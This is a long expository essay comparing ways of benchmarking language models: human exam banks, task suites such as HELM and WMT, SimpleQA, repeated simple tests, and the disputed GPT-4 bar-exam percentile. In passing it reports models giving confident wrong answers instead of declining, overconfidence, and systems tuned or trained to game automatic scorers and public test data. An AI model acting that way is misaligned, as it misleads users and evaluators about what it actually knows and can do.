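The LSAT has one overall score, which runs from 120 to 180 in LSAC's *LSAT Percentiles*. This would explain why AGIEval gives the same two figures, 56% and 91%, for all three LSAT sections. The figures therefore can't show whether candidates also find analytical reasoning harder than reading. *From LSAT* (2021) gives a more direct measure for 2019–2020, when the median candidate scored 152 and answered 58.0% of questions correctly. A score of 152 is 53% of the way from 120 to 180, so rescaling would make people look slightly worse than they were, whereas it made them look better in the SAT example.

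GPT-4 outscored the median LSAT candidate both on AGIEval and on the official scale. It answered about 71% of AGIEval's 1,000 LSAT questions correctly, despite doing poorly in analytical reasoning. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 163 on the official scale, better than 88% of candidates, and that AI has since reached the maximum of 180.

The claim that GPT-4 beat the average person in mathematics competitions is much weaker. The human figures come from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which gave six university students an hour to solve 20 problems, doing all calculations by hand. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. AGIEval's "average" of 40% is the score of the weakest student, who disliked mathematics, while the mean of the six was 72%. GPT-4 scored 47.7%, above the weakest student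 but far below the mean. Six students also poorly represent the 300,000 people who enter the AMC each year.

On the lawyer qualification test, the "average" people had no legal experience and the "top" people were legal professionals. Both groups had passages that a search engine had found for each question, but GPT-4 did not. Liu and colleagues tested three postgraduates on 500 of the civil service questions. AGIEval's "average" score is the mean of the three postgraduates' scores, and its "top" score counts a question as correct if any of them got it right.

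So none of the 20 tasks has a figure for how often real candidates answered its questions correctly. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced LogiEval, a bank of logic questions from the LSAT, the GMAT, the Chinese civil service exam and others. LogiEval does include human accuracy figures, taken from statistics compiled after the examinations.

### Pass marks and written answers

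If a model takes the whole paper, its score can be compared with the official pass mark, without working out an average candidate's score. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) made this comparison using Taiwanese legal examinations, including essay questions, which other models marked. To pass the bar examination, a candidate must rank in the top third and score more than 400 points, or roughly 350 without the Chinese essay. The examination for judges and prosecutors admits only about the top 5–10% of those who reach its second stage, and no model reached that threshold. The models included GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

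*Pass or Fail?* (2026) likewise kept open-ended questions in two Greek examination benchmarks and used Google's Gemma 3 model to mark the answers. Keeping these questions restores some of what AGIEval removed, but a model replaces the official marker as well as the candidate.

*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, tested people on some of its open questions but deliberately did not compare them directly with models, because law students write concisely under time pressure that models don't face. Human experts also agreed less with the judging models' marks when the answers came from people. A pass mark set for human markers may therefore mean something different when a model does the marking.

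### C-Eval and Chinese knowledge

AGIEval included Chinese questions partly to test models in a second language. Another group went further and built a bank entirely from Chinese examinations. In 2023, Huang, Bai and colleagues, in *C-EVAL*, presented 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects at four levels:

| Level | Subjects | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 7 | 1,409 |
| High school | 8 | 1,594 |
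| College | 25 | 6,249 |
| Professional | 12 | 4,696 |

C-Eval's subjects include physics, veterinary medicine, Mao Zedong Thought and modern Chinese history, as well as the qualifying exams for tax accountants and tour guides. Huang and colleagues took most questions from mock examinations rather than national papers because models were less likely to have seen the mock questions in training. This made the benchmark somewhat less official, and the results compare models with random guessing rather than with human candidates.

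With no worked examples, GPT-4 scored 66.4%, ChatGPT 51.0% and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 50.5%. On eight difficult subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry, GPT-4's score fell to 53.3%.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in other languages by translating an English benchmark. Huang and colleagues argued that even a flawless translation would not be enough to evaluate a model meant for use in China, because its users will ask about Chinese law, history and culture, and an English test has few questions about them.

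One of their results fits this argument. GLM-130B, a Tsinghua University model trained on English and Chinese, trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science and technology but by only 1.1 points in the humanities. Huang and colleagues thought that its additional Chinese data had helped with local knowledge. The comparison involves only two models, though, and many C-Eval questions have nothing to do with China, such as one on how the shape of the Lorenz curve, a graph of income distribution, relates to inequality.

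### Local questions compared with translated ones

Many countries now have their own examination banks. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026), for example, includes questions from Kyrgyzstan's national university-entrance test, obtained from the education ministry. To find out whether such banks are needed, researchers have to measure a model's language ability separately from its knowledge of the country.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from school and university exams, professional certificates and tests such as those for driving licences. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they need. Some questions, such as those in pure mathematics, have the same answer everywhere, while others, such as those about folk practices or traditional instruments, depend on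 knowledge found mainly in local sources. Human annotators chose the same category as GPT-5.5 in 76% of the cases they checked.

The table gives accuracy on these two kinds of question, averaged over languages:

| Model | Same answer everywhere: original | In English | Local knowledge: original | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
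| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3% | 71.6% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7% | 66.8% | 45.3% | 45.6% |

Llama scored 10 points higher in English on questions with the same answer everywhere, so part of its difficulty with them was the original language. On local questions it gained almost nothing, which suggests that it lacked the information to answer them in any language. The two stronger models scored lower in English, with the largest drop on local questions. They may retrieve local facts more easily in the language of the training text that contained them. The translations may also have lost information, because the name of a dish or an instrument may have no English equivalent.

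AGIEval's civil service questions show that the effect of translation can depend on how a model answers. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 58.8% on the Chinese originals and 49.3% on the English translations, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with 651 questions in each language. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 57.5% on the originals and 57.8% on the translations.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) also found that language made little difference, using 433 questions on electrical and computer engineering in Persian and English. We would expect this if local knowledge is the main obstacle, because engineering questions require little of it.

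These studies translated local questions into English (or, in the Iranian case, paired the two), whereas Huang and colleagues worried about English tests translated into other languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined that practice in *Gold vs. Translation*. They gave 29 models machine-translated MMLU questions and locally written tests in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and checked whether both kinds of test ranked the models the same way.

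Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree no more than expected by chance. It was 0.89 for tests that share much of their content with MMLU, such as school examinations, but only 0.51 for a set of questions about Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties, these values mean that about 95% and 76% of pairs of models, respectively, would be in the same order on both tests.

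Large models tend to beat small ones on almost any test, so some of this agreement reflects model size rather than anything specific to MMLU. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether scores on the translated questions still helped to predict scores on the local ones after accounting for model size and reading ability in the language. They did for Swedish university-entrance and medical licensing questions, explaining a further 12.8% of the variation between models. They added nothing significant for the questions about Swedish people and events, but that set was also the only one without answer options, so the format may be partly responsible.

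Chinese and English examination banks also rank models much alike. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared results on C-Eval, AGIEval, MMLU and three similar benchmarks, and found that the six formed a single cluster. A new national bank may therefore add little to what is known about which model is generally stronger at school subjects. Testing whether a model can answer questions about Swedish public life or Chinese law still requires questions on those subjects, which a translation of MMLU would not provide.

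## The case for varied tasks and simpler tests

A bank of Swedish or Chinese questions covers new subjects, but it is still an examination. People also ask language models to translate letters, summarise reports, follow detailed instructions or simply talk, and MMLU tests none of these tasks. Some researchers would therefore rather test such tasks directly. They also object that an examination score counts only right answers. Two models that both score 80% may differ in how confident they are when wrong, how easily a typing error changes their answers, and whether they would give the same answers if asked again.

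### Abilities that few users need

In a March 2025 blog post, *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Ehud Reiter argued that most standard benchmarks measure abilities that few people use. He wrote that very few users want a language model to solve mathematics problems or answer complex scientific questions, yet developers optimise their models for both. He made an exception for programming, which many people use models for. Even in programming, researchers often choose a simple test over a better one that is complicated and expensive to run.

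Reiter works on AI that supports patients, where models repeatedly produce text that upsets people. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at avoiding this, but the standard benchmarks did not measure the improvement. He described a circle in which researchers have few benchmarks for emotional sensitivity, so they consider it less important and have little interest in building more. He had tried and failed to get support for building one himself.

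The post gives no figures on what people use models for, and its claim about mathematics looks too strong, if only because students use models for homework. MMLU also covers medicine and law, which people ask chatbots about. But the point about patients still holds, because a model can know the right treatment and still word bad news cruelly, and a multiple-choice question would not reveal that.

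One reader replied to Reiter that existing benchmarks could still be useful if researchers labelled each question with the mental abilities it requires. The reader's team had used such labels, with good results, to predict how models would do on new tasks. Reiter objected that those tasks still looked artificial. The reader agreed and said the next step was to check the predictions against real tasks.

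Commercial testing has since moved somewhat closer to what Reiter argued for. Artificial Analysis now classifies five of the nine tests in its main index as knowledge work or coding.

### HELM and BIG-bench

In 2022, two projects tried to widen the task suite instead of replacing it. One was HELM, the Stanford project for which Mai and Liang later reran MMLU. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes its design, which starts with a list of things worth testing. Each "scenario" combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as judging whether English film reviews are positive. The core set has 16 scenarios.

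HELM measures six things besides accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Robustness is how well it answers when the input has small changes, such as typing errors. Fairness is whether the model works equally well for different groups of people. Bias refers to stereotypes in its output, and toxicity to abusive language. Efficiency covers the time and computing resources the model needs.

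Suppose model A scores 82% on clean questions and 70% on the same questions with typing errors, while model B scores 80% and 79%. A ranking by accuracy on clean questions puts A first, but a company whose customers type on their phones should probably choose B.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls HELM one of the better large benchmarks and praises it for testing over 30 models in a standard way and publishing the result on every item. But a suite that covers many tasks can still test each of them narrowly. HELM's sentiment task uses a single set of English film reviews, partly because good variations on test items take so long to write. A high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model would judge the sentiment of, say, complaints from Spanish hotel guests.

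The other project was BIG-bench, whose name is short for Beyond the Imitation Game and alludes to Turing's test. It has more than 200 tasks, and anyone may submit another with an explanation of why the ability it tests matters. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its organisers thought earlier benchmarks focused on things models could already do, and so could not reveal unexpected abilities that appear as models grow. Early large models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did poorly on it compared with human experts.

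Open submission brings variety, but the resulting collection reflects what contributors found interesting and, like MMLU's list of subjects, is not a random sample.

The wider suite still included examinations. HELM Lite, a smaller version with ten scenarios, includes MMLU and a set of medical examination questions alongside translation, questions about stories and school mathematics. Reiter was disappointed by a later version, HELM Capabilities, because it had no applied tests, such as software development, and included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), which he thought measured much the same thing.

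### Would examination scores have predicted the best translator?

Translation is a good test case because it is a common use of language models and researchers have long experience of judging it by hand. WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, runs a contest for translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Teams entered 36, and the organisers added 24 by collecting translations from language models and popular online services.

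The contest covered 30 language pairs, and people judged the output for about half of them. The organisers looked for recent texts that models were unlikely to have seen in training, including news articles from February 2025, social media threads and transcribed videos. For these three kinds of text, they used a program to estimate how hard each document was to translate and kept the hardest.

For most language pairs, professional annotators marked where each translation contained errors and rated it from 0 to 100. For English-to-Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese translations, they used a more detailed scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. *Remedy* (2025), which introduced an automatic measure of translation quality, describes this scheme as the most reliable way to judge very good translations.

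Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Models still struggled with non-standard input, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair when software did the scoring, but human judges placed it considerably lower. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned of this possibility in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Some systems produce several translations and keep the one that an automatic measure rates highest, which gives them an advantage when a similar measure does the scoring. The organisers of the next contest, WMT (2026), again planned to use human judges.

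Examination scores could not have predicted the whole ranking, because an online translation service cannot answer examination questions. Among general-purpose models, the scores would probably have separated strong models from weak ones, since size helps with both examinations and translation. They would have been much less useful near the top, where examination scores are close together, or for languages such as Maasai and Bhojpuri, which were both in the contest. A model may answer questions on a subject well in English and still handle another language badly, as Llama 3.1's results suggested.

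Correlating the two rankings across the general-purpose models would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The failure of automatic scoring doesn't settle it. Automatic scoring failed because a system can choose the translation that a scoring program rates highest, which wouldn't raise the system's score on a law examination.

Examinations leave out other tasks besides translation. Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues tested models in 30 languages on five kinds of problem, including open-ended writing and summarising a text in a different language, in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*.

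### SimpleQA and the right to decline

A simpler way to change the examination is to remove the answer options and let the model say that it doesn't know. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, did this in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. One of them is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (It was Michio Sugeno.)

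Each question must have a single answer that won't change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this rule because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. The question has to ask for either a city or a company. A question went in only if two people independently reached the same answer. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the key. Wei and colleagues estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

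A second model compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, while "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies and disagreed with only two of the marks.

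These were some of the results in 2024:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude, but it almost never declined to answer and gave far more wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and −p points for a wrong answer. With p = 0, GPT-4o leads Claude by 9.3 points per 100 questions. With p = 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude −7.2. Claude leads when p is above about 0.38.

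The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is c, answering earns c − p(1 − c) on average, which is positive only when c is greater than p/(1 + p). That threshold is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. MMLU has no penalty for wrong answers, so leaving a question blank never raises a model's expected score.

Wei and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but every model they tested this way was overconfident.

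SimpleQA doesn't address Reiter's complaint, since few people need to know facts such as who won an engineering award in 2010. Wei and colleagues also left open whether a model that gets short answers right will be equally accurate in a long text full of facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes a way to find out. A model answers five short questions separately, then one long question that combines all five, and a second model checks whether the facts agree.

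### Easy questions, asked again and again

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that almost anyone could pass. It has 544 elementary prompts, more than half of them with images. One has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

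The prompts come in 136 families of four, each consisting of one original and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. To earn credit for a family, a model has to answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they earned credit for only 85.8% of families. Some drop is inevitable. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four answers right in a row is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 88.5%. For 16 answers the chance is much lower:

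| Accuracy on one attempt | All 4 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 72.4% |

The five models did far better than predicted in the last column, so their errors were not independent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models tested, got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors had been independent, it would have earned credit for about 70% of families, but it earned credit for 92.4%. Its 2.2% error rate amounts to an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family of 16. Only 7.6% of families had any wrong answers, so those families averaged between four and five each. Astra's errors were therefore concentrated in particular kinds of question.

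Many of these questions involved images. Across all the models, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and simple miscounting of objects for 23%.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates add up when a model works through many steps without supervision. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half after 23 steps. That calculation assumes errors are independent, so a model whose errors mostly involve images could do much better on a long task without images.

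The questions were chosen because models fail them, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would look absurd to a person. SimpleQA likewise excludes any question that all four of its test models answered correctly.

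People also compare less well with models than the title suggests. At least three of four human raters answered each original prompt correctly, but Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, well below the best models. People should also have to give 16 correct answers before anyone takes 85.8% as a sign that models are less reliable than people.

With only 136 families, chance also noticeably affects the ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The standard error of each score is between 3 and 4 points, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance if the two sets of results are uncorrelated.

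### The four designs compared

| | Examination bank | Task suite | Short factual test | Repeated simple test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | Low, if the questions already exist | High, since each task needs its own material | Moderate, with at least two people per question | Moderate, with new prompts and several variations of each |
| Ease of scoring | Very easy with answer options | Hard for translation, summaries and conversation | Easy, with a second model as marker | Easy, but the model must answer many times |
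| Human comparison | Potentially very good, from real candidates | Good where people do the same task, as in WMT | Weak, since the people checking answers used sources | A few raters, on single attempts |
| Exposure to contamination | High for old public questions | High for public data, lower for new texts | High once the questions are public | Lower, since 432 of the 544 prompts are private |
| Diagnostic value | Strengths and weaknesses by subject | Strengths and weaknesses by task, and by measure in HELM | Separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance | Shows which simple skills fail, and how often |

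Examinations are clearly cheaper to turn into benchmarks. Teachers and examination boards have already written the questions, and the students who assembled MMLU only had to collect them. WMT needs new texts and professional judges every year to test translation alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because free text is hard to evaluate. WMT's results support this reasoning, since five years later automatic scoring still ranked the wrong translation system first. SimpleQA is a reasonable compromise, but only because its answers are a few words long.

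They can also reply that millions of people take official examinations under controlled conditions, whereas Humanity's First Exam relied on four raters per prompt. But benchmarks have mostly not used this advantage so far, since AGIEval's human figures did not come from candidates' results on the same questions. WMT's comparison is fairer in one respect, because the same judges rate human and machine translations and no scores need to be converted.

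Contamination is a harder objection for defenders of examination questions to answer. Old examination papers are all over the web, so researchers can no longer do as Google DeepMind did and keep the questions private. But task suites have the same weakness when their data are public. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this by deliberately training "cheating" models on the test questions of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. Examination boards also set new papers every year, which researchers could use just as WMT uses recent news.

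For diagnosis, much of what these newer designs add is a scoring method that examination banks can also use. Hendrycks and colleagues already measured calibration on MMLU. Anyone can deduct marks for wrong answers, or reword a question about glucose and ask it 16 times. But no scoring rule can make a multiple-choice question test whether a model can translate a text or write a considerate letter to a patient, so researchers still need other tasks for those abilities.

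## The case that examinations for people do not measure machines

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the theory papers of three examinations for sommeliers, who choose and serve wine in restaurants. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores of 92% on the introductory paper, 86% at the next level and 77% at the advanced level. GPT-4 got these scores without ever tasting wine, whereas a person with the same scores has almost certainly tasted a lot of it.

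Examinations often leave necessary abilities untested, and the gap is easy to overlook. A bar examination doesn't test whether candidates can interview a nervous client or recognise that a case is beyond them. People who have learned enough law to pass usually have such abilities or can pick them up at work, so a pass is a reasonable basis for a licence. Some researchers object to examination benchmarks because nothing guarantees that a language model able to pass also has the untested abilities or can learn them.

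### Why a model's pass may mean less than a person's

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection soon after GPT-4's release, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), a post on their blog AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that a model's training data is so large that it will include something close to almost any examination question, even if the exact question is new. The model can therefore get by with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. For people, the reasoning they develop for the examination is also useful at work. A model that has relied on similar examples may have little to draw on when a court issues an unexpected judgment or a new technology raises a legal question. (They also found signs that GPT-4 had memorised some programming problems, but this argument doesn't depend on that.)

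They added that any two bar examination questions are, in a sense, more like each other than like anything a lawyer does at work. Training on old examination questions could therefore raise a model's score more than its usefulness, even if none of those questions is on the test. Deleting exact copies of the test questions from the training data would not prevent this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also complained that professional examinations put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard way. They agreed with the linguist Emily Bender that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots. They wanted researchers to measure how well models do professionals' actual tasks, and to study professionals who use models at work.

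Parts of this argument apply to people too. Most bar candidates pay for courses in how to take the test, and critics complained about the examination's emphasis on knowledge long before GPT-4. The claim about shallow reasoning has also weakened since 2023. The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems each year, so resemblance to old ones can hardly explain all of a model's gold-medal score in 2025. But a model could reason very well about mathematics and still lack abilities that a lawyer's clients take for granted.

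### Validity depends on who takes the test

Specialists in educational measurement put the objection more generally. They treat validity as a property of a particular use of the scores with a particular group of test-takers, not of the test itself. For example, a history exam in English may be a good measure of what native speakers know about history, but recent immigrants' scores on it may depend mostly on how well they read English.

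*Measuring what Matters*, a review of benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, describes several kinds of evidence for validity. A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of an ability, predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, and convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. To check the predictive validity of a bar examination, researchers could follow candidates into legal practice and see whether those with higher scores became better lawyers, but even a strong result would be evidence only about people.

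People and language models can also find different questions hard. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A person who can solve such a problem could usually solve it with larger numbers too, given a calculator. Bean and colleagues warn that a language model's score on these problems would not predict how well it does with larger numbers, which models find difficult. Examiners also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who understands one version will normally understand the others. A model may understand one wording and not another. But a question about an obscure fact may be too hard for most people and easy for a model that has processed a million pages on the subject.

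GPT-4's results also combined strengths and weaknesses in ways that would be surprising in a person. It scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination but only at about the 54th on the writing section. On the Advanced Placement examinations, it got the top mark, 5, in biology and art history but only a 2 in English literature.

Bean and colleagues also examined how often benchmark designers address validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

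The review found that 53.4% of the articles, or about 238, presented some evidence of construct validity. This was a fairly low bar, since an argument that the design captured what users wanted could count. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% drew on human examinations or other existing sources. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often had to use judgment. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

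### GPT-4 and the bar examination

The best-known claim in OpenAI's report was that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, describe how they ran this test. They used the Uniform Bar Examination, a 12-hour examination that many American states use to license lawyers:

| Part | Task | Maximum | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
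|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | Six essay questions | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Multistate Performance Test | Two legal documents, written from supplied materials | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | 400 | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI's report gives GPT-4's total on the Uniform Bar Examination as 298 and places it at about the 90th percentile. The pass mark ranges from 260 to 273 depending on the state, so that score would pass in every state that uses the exam.

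In its announcement *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, the Illinois Institute of Technology, where Katz teaches, concluded that AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this kind of inference. Katz and colleagues were more cautious in their paper, warning that GPT-4 might still invent sources or misinterpret facts, and they recommended keeping a person involved.

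Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, questioned the 90th-percentile figure reported for GPT-4. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the examination, doesn't publish percentiles for it. The figure fits an unofficial conversion from the Illinois bar examination of February 2019, in which a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the February examination have already failed in July. In February 2021, for instance, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The median score was about 264 in the February data and 282 in the July data, so the same score ranks much higher in February.

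Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Even that group includes repeat candidates, about 23% of the total nationally, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the examination for the first time. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, which puts the average total at about 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

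standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / z

The share of candidates who fail determines z, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark. His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.31 standard deviations, above the mean, which puts it ahead of about 62% of first-time candidates.

These are his estimates for each comparison group:

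| Comparison group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for candidates who passed, but the bell curve above agrees with the 45th in his table.)

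The written half is the least certain part of GPT-4's bar exam score. Official graders use a detailed marking guide and practise on 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks are consistent. A law professor and a lawyer from the research team marked GPT-4's answers together, comparing them with good answers from real candidates. They also gave GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately because this produced more detailed answers. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* estimates that if the true written score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on that half. It would still have passed, because its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270.

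When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of questions right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But the prompt made a considerable difference. With a bare instruction to answer the question, GPT-4 scored 70.9%, which would put it at the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers. With worked examples and a carefully written prompt, it scored 79.5%, which would put it at the 87th.

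Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they considered the 90th percentile conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had harmed students' learning. Leaving out the essays does bring the estimate closer to theirs, since GPT-4 was at the 86th percentile of July candidates on multiple choice. But neither point is a reason to compare GPT-4 with a group made up mostly of people who had failed before, so the July figures are a better guide to how its score ranks among people.

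Even a correct percentile would not establish what the score means for a machine. Oranje (2023), who directed assessment programmes at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, wrote in its journal that he was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score. He reasoned that anyone with access to all the judicial expertise in the world should answer every question correctly, and he blamed the errors on training data that includes inaccurate text by non-experts. Martínez similarly compared GPT-4 to a candidate who takes a closed-book examination with the book open. A score that is impressive for someone working from memory may therefore be modest for a system trained on much of the written internet.

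The bar exam's performance test is some evidence against this view. It supplies all the law that candidates need, set in an imaginary state whose rules may differ from real ones, so remembered law can mislead them. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on this test than on the essays, but it averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both. However, the same two people marked both, and they didn't use the official procedure.

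Martínez had further doubts about using the examination to judge legal competence, and some of them apply to people as well. The examination tests general principles instead of the law of any one state, and lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. Candidates also have little reason to aim much higher than the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it does on the LSAT, where a better score helps with admission to law school. GPT-4 did worse on the written half, which is closer to a lawyer's work. A person at the 79th percentile in multiple choice would probably write better than average essays, but Martínez estimated that GPT-4's essays were slightly below average.

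### Medical licensing questions and medical help

The evidence from medicine is more direct, because researchers have compared licensing questions with tasks closer to practice. Models now do very well on the questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports scores from 67.5% to 94.7% on MedQA, a benchmark based on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which people pass with a score of about 60%.

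Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people who consult language models benefit from the models' medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each one. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them to act as the patient. Participants named the conditions they considered and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

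The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
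|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without an assigned model chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

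The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation with participants than when they had the whole scenario, and participants then often failed to include it in their answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important details. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models usually suggested two or three conditions, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were not correct much more often. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

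To test whether examination questions would have predicted these results, the researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The 236 questions are spread over ten scenarios, so each score rests on about 24 questions on average and has a standard error of roughly 8 points at 80% accuracy. The comparison also covers only three models. It mainly tests whether people do better on the topics a model knows best, and can't show whether a model with a higher overall examination score gives more useful advice.

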